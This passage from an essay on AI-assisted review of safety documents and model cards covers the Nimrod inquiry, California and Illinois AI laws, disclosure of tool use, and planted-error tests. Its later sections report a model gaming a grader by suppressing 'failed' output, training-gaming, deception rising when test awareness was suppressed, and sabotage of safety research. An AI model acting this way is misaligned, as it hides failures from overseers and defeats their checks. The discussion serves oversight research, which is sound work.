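This is more useful than a signature on the cover because the owner can see what Dolny checked and how, and that somebody else has to check the summary. Two sections can each look fine to the people who wrote them and still contradict each other, as happened with "low" and "very low" in Anthropic's card.

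The accountable owner signs for the whole document. She doesn't have to trace every figure, but she should read the main claims, the summary and all open findings, and check a sample of figures herself. She shouldn't issue the document if there is a section for which she can't name anyone who holds the evidence.

Dividing the work creates a serious risk that each person will assume another has checked the difficult part. This happened with the safety case for a British military aircraft, years before LLMs were available.

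### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked or overflowed and ignited on a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led a two-year inquiry, and the UK government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

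Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a training company's reprint of his executive summary, describes how three organisations produced the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser.

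BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

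The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have helped. In a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that none of the personnel at the Nimrods' home base had any part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Almost everyone who worked on it already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for 30 years.

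Haddon-Cave also said in the speech that the ministry had "entirely outsourced" the safety case to the manufacturer. But according to his report, the ministry's own team did the last phase and misjudged the fatal hazard. Bringing the work in-house, as he recommended, would therefore not have been enough. The team also needed to read the reports and talk to the engineers at the base. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case written with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

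An AI review tool could help with some of these failures and repeat others:

| Failure | How a tool could help | How a tool could repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| BAE hid the number of open hazards | Count the hazards marked "Open" and show the total before anyone signs | Summarise the slides, which omit them |
| Signatories hadn't read the reports | Point them to the passages that matter most | Give them a summary to read instead |
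| Staff assumed that the aircraft was safe | Ask how 30 years of flying shows that fuel can't reach the pipe | Write a fluent argument from the 30 years |
| Operators had no part in the work | Send questions to the maintenance crews | Send every question to the contractor |

The count of open hazards is probably the most useful item here, and it doesn't need an LLM. If BAE had known the ministry would run that count on the hazard log, it would have had much less to gain from a misleading presentation. A search of incident records could have helped too. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". A tool with access to both the incident records and the hazard log could have flagged the rupture as a possible reason to change H73's rating.

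But somebody would still have had to answer the tool's query properly, and a team willing to rate H73 "Tolerable" on poor evidence could have dismissed it just as easily. AI could also make things worse, because the contractor, the ministry and the adviser might each have assumed that the tool had read the reports.

AI could also make safety cases longer. Haddon-Cave complained that they were often thick to justify the consultants' invoices, and an LLM can produce that kind of bulk with little effort. He wanted them short and easy to understand, with front-line operators playing a major part in writing them. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that people would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA,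 but it rejected the new name.

### Blaming the last person to click

After an accident, investigators can easily identify the person who accepted a bad edit, because her name is in the disposition log, but it's harder to find out who left her too little time to check it. In his 2013 speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave warned that it is easy to blame "the guy with the screwdriver" and overlook the organisation's part in an accident.

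Suppose a manager gives an author two hours to deal with 240 findings, which leaves 30 seconds for each, when checking a log takes five minutes. She accepts the softened warning without checking the log, and a patient later receives the wrong dose. She endorsed the sentence and should have to explain why. But the manager had in effect already decided that nobody would check it, and should have to explain that decision too.

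Haddon-Cave's report is a reasonable model because he criticised senior leaders without excusing the people who signed. He held individuals at BAE, the ministry's project team and QinetiQ primarily responsible for their organisations' failures on the safety case. He also criticised two successive heads of defence logistics for presiding over years of cuts and reorganisation that distracted people from safety.

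An organisation that always blames the person who accepted a suggestion will also get worse information. Authors will reject suggestions to keep their names off them, or settle problems in conversation and leave them out of the log.

It is fair to hold an owner accountable only if she has time, access to the evidence and the power to refuse. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer who works on regulatory policy, covers much of this in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. He writes about US agencies that use LLMs to draft regulations, but they face the same problem of having more text to review than people can read.

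Ascher argues that an agency should use only as much LLM output as its human reviewers have time to check. If Larch's team can properly check 60 findings before the release, it shouldn't run a tool that returns 240 and treat all of them as reviewed. It can check the serious findings first, postpone the release, or mark the unchecked ones as open.

Ascher also advises agencies not to use an LLM's output if verifying it would take as much work as doing the analysis from scratch. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but can hardly check whether it fits every relevant decision. By this test, "these two passages disagree" is a good output for a review tool because the author can compare the two in a minute, while "this safety case contains no contradictions" is a bad one because she would have to reread the whole case to confirm it.

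Access means the owner can open the logs, speak to the people who ran the tests and see what the tool received. Ascher would also show reviewers the prompts, because an LLM tends to give people the answer they seem to want. "Check that this section supports a rating of very low" may well produce a different review from "What rating does this section support?"

The power to refuse is the hardest of these to secure. An owner whose manager can overrule her within an hour is a poor safeguard and will still get the blame. A simple remedy is to make whoever overrules her the accountable owner, who then signs in her place. A vice president can still issue Larch's safety case with the children's dose limit unresolved, but must then explain that decision to the hospital.

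### What the law requires

For some AI developers, accountability is more than good practice, because the law punishes false statements. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their frontier AI frameworks, which set out how they manage those risks.

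SB 53 requires developers to publish certain information about their models. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, they may do so in a system card or model card. An edit to one of these cards that looks stylistic could therefore change a statement that the law covers.

The penalty section in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2025) bases the fine on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. It also covers a large developer that breaks its own framework. It doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to them too. The company is fined, not the employee who clicked "accept", so the employee may be accountable for the text while the company is liable for it.

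The bill makes an exception for statements that were reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. A California Assembly analysis lists this exception among the changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million.

A corrected typo is very unlikely to be material, but a changed risk rating might be. Suppose the assessors at a large developer conclude that a catastrophic risk is "low", a tool changes this to "very low" to match another section, and the author accepts the edit unread. She may honestly believe that the card is accurate, so the company could argue that it acted in good faith. It would have a harder time arguing that it was reasonable to let a tool change the rating unchecked.

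Illinois has gone further and will require audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act obliges large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. This duty isn't in force yet. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later. (The two law firms disagree about whether the governor signed it on 6 or 7 July 2026. A review tool given both articles should flag the difference and look for the state's own record.)

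Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at the process rather than the substance. He also cited a former railway inspector's complaint to the earlier Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom checked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Similarly, an Illinois auditor might confirm that a developer ran its review tool and recorded a decision on every finding, but not learn that most of the rejections were wrong. To discover this, the auditor would have to recheck some of the findings against the original records.

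### Could an ignored finding count against the developer?

Suppose a large developer publishes a false statement about catastrophic risk, and its log shows that a review tool had reported the error two weeks earlier. It is an open question whether California could use the log to defeat the good-faith exception. The exception's wording doesn't settle this, but it does suggest what a court would have to consider.

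If an employee read the finding, believed it and published the statement anyway, it would be hard to claim good faith. If she looked into the finding and rejected it because she had opened the wrong log, she made an honest mistake, and her recorded reason would help the company prove it. A recorded reason of "Not a real issue" would help much less, because it shows that the company received a warning but not that anyone looked into it.

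Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody opened the tool's finding. The developer could argue that no employee knew what it contained, so nobody acted in bad faith. The state could reply that the developer ran the tool because it expected errors, and that publishing the document without reading the results was unreasonable.

The tool's precision could matter, because a careful company might reasonably ignore most findings if nearly all of them are false, but has a much weaker excuse if most are real. A court would also have to guard against hindsight, since a few of 500 rejected findings are likely to prove correct, and those will look obvious after an accident.

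Some lawyers may conclude that it's legally safer not to run the tool, or to delete its findings. Either choice would be bad for safety and might not even protect the company, because a developer with no record of its checks has little evidence that its statements were reasonable. SB 53's one rule about keeping records, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule probably doesn't cover a finding that was never part of the document.

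Legislators could reduce the incentive by making clear that a reasoned rejection is not in itself evidence of bad faith. Until they do, a developer can probably best protect itself by running only as many checks as its staff can handle and recording why they rejected each serious finding.

### What to disclose about the tool

Readers of a safety document can't judge how much a tool's review is worth unless they know what the tool did. Journals already ask authors for some of this. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the ICMJE tells them to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose, and warns that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. DergiPark's *Information Note to Authors on the Use of AI in Article Preparation* also asks for the tool's version and manufacturer. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted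 technologies* requires authors to state which elements of the work AI generated.

A safety document needs all of this, but also what the tool saw and who approved its changes. "We used AI to help review this document" would be true of a tool that checked every figure against the logs and of one that looked for missing commas. For the revision of Larch's safety case whose log appeared earlier, a useful statement might be:

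> On 18 May, we used Tern 4.1 to check this safety case against the refusal test log, the pharmacy rota and the hospital contract. Tern did not have the incident records. It corrected 12 spellings without asking. It also reported four possible errors. We accepted two, rejected one and have not settled the fourth, which concerns whether tests of version 1.2 apply to version 1.3. H. Reid approved the change to Section 7, and M. Dolny approved the change to the refusal rate. We wrote both changes ourselves.

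The hospital can see from this that nobody has used the tool to compare the safety case with the incident of 9 May, and that it should ask about version 1.3 before installing the model. If Tern's makers later discover that version 4.1 skips tables, the developer can use the tool's version number to find every document it checked with that version and check their tables again.

Reporting a low number of findings may lead readers to trust the document more than they should. The developer should therefore also report the tool's measured recall on similar documents, or say that it doesn't have this figure.

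Some details should stay out of the public version, because a finding might describe a weakness in Larch's safeguards that an attacker could use before the team repairs it. The developer can publish the short statement and give the full log in confidence to the hospital's safety staff or a regulator. It should take the same care when sharing a draft with the review tool. The ICMJE warns editors and reviewers not to upload manuscripts to AI systems that can't assure confidentiality, and a draft safety case may contain more dangerous secrets than a medical paper does.

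## Independent review and measuring what is missed

A developer that doesn't want to send a confidential draft to another company can have one of its own models review it. Anthropic did this with the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card includes a short review by Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and closely related model, under the heading "Claude's review of this assessment". The review covers the alignment chapter, which examines whether Mythos 5 deceives people, works around restrictions or pursues aims of its own.

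A reviewer like this can see far more than an outsider, but it may make the same mistakes as the people and models whose work it checks.

### A model reviews its relatives

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the chapter and access to many of its internal Slack channels, which held most of the staff's discussion of the assessment. The model could send other AI agents to look into particular points. Anthropic prompted it to compare the draft with the discussions and look for material misrepresentations, missing concerns and other important failings, focusing on high-level issues rather than typos. Anthropic also asked it to write a short opinion that the company could publish.

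Mythos Preview wrote that the chapter was a fair and accurate summary, and that every substantive concern it had found in the internal record appeared there with figures. It also listed three limits. The chapter leaves out problems that Anthropic fixed during development, and commercial secrecy restricts the detail in a few places. Anthropic had expected Mythos 5 to be worse than earlier models in some ways, as a side effect of improving something else, but the chapter doesn't explain those decisions, and readers could hardly have worked them out from the test results.

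Anthropic replied that the review was "broadly reasonable", though perhaps slightly warmer than the model's own list of candidate concerns seemed to merit. Anthropic didn't publish that list with the review, so readers can't judge whether the tone was justified.

Mythos Preview commented on the draft without editing it. It also mistakenly referred to "my alignment properties", as if it were Mythos 5. Anthropic left those words in and explained the error in a caption. This was better than silently changing "my" to "Mythos 5's", because readers should know that the reviewer had misidentified the model it was reviewing.

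Mythos Preview had already reviewed two other cards in this way. In April 2026, it again called the draft a fair summary when reviewing the card for Claude Opus 4.7, but it had stronger reservations. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a blog post about that card, quotes the review at length. The model wrote that staff had worked under "real time pressure", would have liked more time to explain some results, and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. It also found some of the summary points "milder" than the detailed sections beneath them.

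The unexplained results concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to it, deception increased slightly more in Opus 4.7 than in previous models. allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Anthropic broadly agreed with the review.

The card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a review by Mythos Preview, which found no false statements but suggested three improvements. The main one concerned signs that Opus 4.8 had speculated during training about how to satisfy whatever was grading its work. Anthropic had concluded that this speculation didn't lead to more bad behaviour. Mythos Preview recommended acknowledging more clearly that Anthropic hadn't tested specifically for "training-gaming", where a model performs for the grader instead of doing the task properly. Anthropic agreed that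 it would ideally have better measurements.

That reply appears directly below the review. But someone who goes straight to Section 6.3.7, where Anthropic discusses the speculation, will find the reassuring conclusion without the caveat. Mythos Preview also suggested connecting users' reports that the model stopped work early with evidence about what was happening inside it. The published list of user feedback mentions the early stopping but not that evidence. A record of what Anthropic decided about each suggestion, like the one in Larch's log, would have shown whether it rejected these two changes or overlooked them.

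### The case for asking an insider

Readers of a published card can't see what worried the staff while they were writing it. Mythos Preview could look for those worries in staff messages, and a model can search months of messages in a few hours. Anthropic also published criticism it had little obvious reason to volunteer, such as the remark about time pressure.

*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an argument from Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and thinks companies should use LLMs this way more often. He argues that a company that gives its own verdict on a messy question may have talked itself into a convenient answer without noticing. If it reports a model's verdict instead, outsiders only have to trust that it didn't blatantly lie about what the model wrote.

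How much this helps depends on what the company asked. As thezvi points out, Anthropic asked whether the draft matched its internal investigations, not whether the assessment was right. If everyone on Slack wrongly believed that a test was sound, the draft would match the discussions, and Mythos Preview could honestly approve it. Similarly, a tool that checks a figure against an incorrect results file can approve a wrong figure.

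The request was also narrow in that Mythos Preview had a draft of only the alignment chapter. The contradiction between "low" and "very low" was in the executive summary and Section 2.4, so readers cannot infer anything about that error from Mythos Preview's approval.

The developer also writes the prompt, chooses the channels and decides whether to publish the result. Even without lying, it could run the review several times and print the kindest version. Suppose half of all runs would raise a serious objection. In four independent runs, the chance of getting at least one without an objection is

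> 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

Nothing in the cards suggests that Anthropic did this, and the critical review of Opus 4.7 is some evidence against it. But the model also produced reviews that weren't published. In earlier attempts, Mythos Preview found its previous reviews on Slack and wrote something very similar, so Anthropic sensibly told it to avoid them. To remove any doubt, a developer could fix the prompt and the number of runs in advance, then publish every result.

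If an AI helps write a safety document, someone else should choose which extracts the reviewing model reads. The Opus 4.8 card describes a case in which a grading model read the last 400 kilobytes of the record of Opus 4.8's work and kept sending the work back because some tests were failing. Opus 4.8 looked up how the grader worked and decided the grader was wrong. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced enough clean output to push the old failures out of the part the grader read.

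### Favouritism and shared mistakes

A model might judge related models too leniently, and Anthropic tests for this. It gives a model records of an AI agent at work, some of which contain unacceptable behaviour, such as the agent giving itself extra permissions. The model scores each record from 0 to 10 for safety. Anthropic tells it that the agent was either Claude or another company's model, and measures how much the label changes the score. Anthropic also varies whether the scoring model is told that it is Claude itself, and whether it can reason before answering.

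Opus 4.7 scored records labelled as Claude's up to 0.4 points higher. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias in any version of the test. Mythos Preview's result matters most here because that model wrote the reviews. *Section 4b*, hugobowne's summary of part of the model's card, reports a bias of under 0.2 points. Two other Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, favoured Claude more.

These effects are small, but the test only measures how a model reacts to a label. All the records came from a small Claude model, whatever the label said. thezvi argues that newer models can probably recognise Claude's style anyway. He would use real records from Claude and from other companies' models, and compare Claude's scores with those of a different judge. Scoring a short record also differs from reviewing a long draft, where the model has to decide which problems are worth mentioning.

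Two models can make the same mistake without favouritism. Suppose Larch's developer trains two models on the same data, and both learn to treat ten minutes as long enough for a break-in test. One drafts the safety case and the other approves it. The second model would have approved the same argument from anybody, so a test for favouritism would give a perfect result of zero.

Anthropic recognises part of this problem. For the Opus 4.8 card, it had Opus 4.7 score how well Opus 4.8 followed the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Anthropic warns that a model may score well because it reasons like its grader. It cites the favouritism test as a reason to think this bias had little effect on the scores. But that test can't rule out shared reasoning, because it changes only the name on the work.

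Related models did much of the other checking for that card. Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts, although researchers then read some of them themselves. A modified version of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview carried out the main behavioural tests. Agreement between closely related models is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated reviewers, though that doesn't mean the models were wrong about Opus 4.8. To find out how often they share mistakes, somebody would have to test them on cases with known answers.

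### Reviewers from outside

| Reviewer | What it can usually see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own model | Drafts, records and internal discussions | May share the mistakes of the model or staff it checks |
| Another developer's model | Whatever the developer is willing to send | Has learned from much of the same public text |
| Outside people with public documents | The published document | Can't trace most claims to a record |
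| Outside people with internal access | Records covered by an agreement | The developer may limit the questions or the time |

Using models from several companies is already practical. Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Opus 4.8 on 346 scenarios and had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score its behaviour. The card gives the average of the three scores. Averaging makes sense for ranking models, but it would be a poor way to review a document, because an error found by only one model could be hidden in the average. A developer should check every finding, even if only one model reports it.

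A developer may hesitate to send its internal discussions to a rival. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did with its attack logs.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* shows what outsiders can do with public documents. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They concluded that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest test results, which depend on internal software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. They also noted that Anthropic gives more information than OpenAI or Google does about comparisons with competitors and about test answers that leaked into training data.

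Simula and Mythos Preview agreed that the card reports where Mythos 5 is less safe than earlier models. Mythos Preview took this as a sign of honesty, but Simula objected that these results get little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Anyone can check whether a figure is in the card, but deciding whether it is prominent enough takes judgement. On that question Simula, an outside reviewer, was noticeably harsher than the developer's own model. Anthropic's remark about the warm tone suggests that Simula's view deserves some weight.

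Outside reviewers also make mistakes, or at least leave out details. Simula writes that Mythos 5 is "about seven times more likely" to compromise safety research than older versions, but doesn't say which ones. The choice matters a great deal because older models behaved differently in AISI's tests for the Opus 4.8 card. AISI inserted the beginning of an attempt to compromise safety research and checked whether the model continued it. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.8 1% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never. A review tool should ask Simula which model it used for the comparison.

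Simula doesn't report that its analysis led to any change in the card. Testing by Andon Labs is a better example of outside work informing changes, although the developer changed the model and not the document. Some recent Claude models had behaved badly in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, in which a model manages a simulated retail business. Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, so it dropped this training for Opus 4.8.

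Andon Labs then found no clear cases of the earlier bad behaviour, but Opus 4.8 did worse in business because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic doesn't say whether it found the problem through the outside tests. The tests did provide evidence that the change had worked and that it had hurt the model's business performance.

It is harder to tell how often outside criticism improves a card, because changelogs rarely record who noticed an error. A short note such as "reported by a reader" could provide this information.

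thezvi suggests letting selected outsiders question Mythos Preview while it has access to Anthropic's internal discussions, with monitoring to prevent leaks. The outsiders would choose the questions, and the model would search material that they could never read in full. METR's investigation at OpenAI combined people and a model in a similar way. For a claim about catastrophic risk, this is probably the best arrangement available, provided that the outsiders can also open the original records and publish their conclusions without the developer's approval. It would be excessive for a routine update to Larch's card.

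### Planting errors

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thomas that he would like to see what happens if Anthropic makes its summary unreasonable to various degrees. If Mythos Preview also approved a draft with a major concern missing, its approval of the real draft would be very weak evidence that the draft is sound.

Anthropic could have tested the reviews of the Opus 4.8 card by preparing one copy without the speculation about graders and another that described it as harmless, then checking whether the reviews changed. It would have had to keep the plan off the Slack channels the model can read. Anthropic doesn't mention such a test in its accounts of the reviews in the Opus 4.8 card or the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card.

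This applies seeding to a document's argument instead of its figures. Suppose Larch's team plants 20 errors in a copy of its model card and the review tool finds 14. The tool's recall is 14/20, or 70%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%.

The team can use this to estimate how many real errors are left. If the tool also found 24 real errors in the card, the estimated total is

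> real errors found / recall = 24 / 0.70 ≈ 34

That leaves about 10 errors undiscovered. At the ends of the interval, the total would be about 28 or 50, with 4 or 26 undiscovered. To measure a recall near 70% to within ten percentage points, the team would need about 80 planted errors, which it could spread over several documents.

An overall figure can also hide a serious weakness:

| Planted errors | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
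|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, such as swapped digits | 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| Judgement, such as an overstated conclusion | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| All | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |

If the team had planted only typing errors, it might have concluded that the tool was nearly perfect. Errors of judgement take longer to write, but real corrections are a good source of ideas. Three days after publishing its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) clarified that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Larch's team could plant a similar error by changing "we tested the range check" to "we tested the dosing safeguards". It could also delete a limitation or change "low" to "very low".

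A second engineer should confirm that each planted error is an error and that the tool has the evidence needed to find it. Otherwise, the tool might score low only because the task was impossible. The team should also include unaltered passages that look suspicious, to see how often the tool flags them.

People can plant only the errors they think of. If nobody at the developer doubts that ten minutes is long enough for a break-in test, nobody there will plant an error about it. So someone from outside the developer should write at least some of the planted errors.

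### Comparing two lists

The team can also estimate the total without planting anything. Suppose a person reviews Larch's card separately from the tool. The tool finds 24 real errors, the person finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The tool therefore found 12 of the person's 18 errors, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all the errors in the card, its 24 must be two-thirds of 36:

> 24 × 18 / 12 = 36

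This is the fish-counting formula that Bloomfield used for defeaters. Together, the tool and the person found 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 different errors, so about six remain. Even if the method's assumptions all hold, chance makes the estimate uncertain enough that the true total could plausibly be as high as 43.

The assumptions usually don't hold. Suppose the card contains ten more errors that neither reviewer could see, perhaps because they come from test runs missing from the folder. Both lists stay the same, and so does the estimate of 36, but the true total is now 46, with 16 errors undiscovered instead of six. The estimate leaves out the extra ten because the formula uses only errors that at least one reviewer found.

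The estimate can also be too low if some errors are merely harder to find than others. Imagine a card with 20 easy errors, each of which a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones with a 20% chance. On average, each reviewer finds 18 easy errors and 4 hard ones, 22 in all. About 17 of these are on both lists:

> 22 × 22 / 17 ≈ 28

The reviewers have found about 27 different errors, so it looks as though only one or two are left. In fact, there are 13.

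Estimating easy and hard errors separately would give the right answer on average. But in a single document, the reviewers may well find none of the same hard errors. The formula then divides by zero, so the team doesn't know how many hard errors remain.

Two models from the same family may miss the same errors, as with Bloomfield's defeaters. If each finds 24 errors and 22 are the same, they have found 26 between them, and the formula estimates a total of about 26. This suggests that almost nothing was missed, even if both models missed many of the same errors. The same problem arises when one reviewer has seen the other's list, which is another reason Anthropic was right to keep Mythos Preview away from its old reviews.

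The estimate of missed errors can be too high. If the tool concentrates on tables and the person on prose, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly all of them. The two reviewers should check the same material separately and be as different as possible. The team should normally treat the estimate as a minimum.

A team can also check the estimates from seeding and overlap against each other. In these examples, the planted errors gave a recall of 70%, and the comparison with the person gave 67%. A second figure of 30% would probably mean that the planted errors were too easy to find, and the team should then look at what the person found that the tool didn't.

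### Keeping the tests safe and up to date

A planted error could end up in the published document. If the team changes a maximum dose from 5 mg to 50 mg to see whether the tool notices, and someone issues the wrong file, readers will be given a dangerously high limit.

The team should therefore plant errors only in a copy and give the list to someone who isn't taking part in the review. Authors should enter genuine corrections in the master document themselves, without merging the files. Before the accountable owner signs, an ordinary program should search the master for every planted error and compare the master with the last clean version. Reviewers should know that some errors are planted, but not which ones. Otherwise they might spend hours searching the logs for the source of a planted number.

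The team should repeat the test after every update to the tool, including changes to the underlying model or the prompt. It should use the same planted errors each time and keep them from the supplier, since a model trained on them will appear to have improved. If the new version finds 16 of the 20 errors instead of 14, the difference could easily be chance. The team should also compare which errors each version found, because a version that finds four more wrong dates but misses two wrong doses that the old one caught scores higher and is worse for the hospital.

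After publication, the team should record every error found, who found it, what kind it was and whether the tool had the evidence to catch it. If the overlap estimate was six remaining errors and customers report nine in three months, the estimate was too low. The team can plant similar errors next time and give the tool any records it lacked. If customers report none, the estimate may have been too high, or few customers may have read the card closely.
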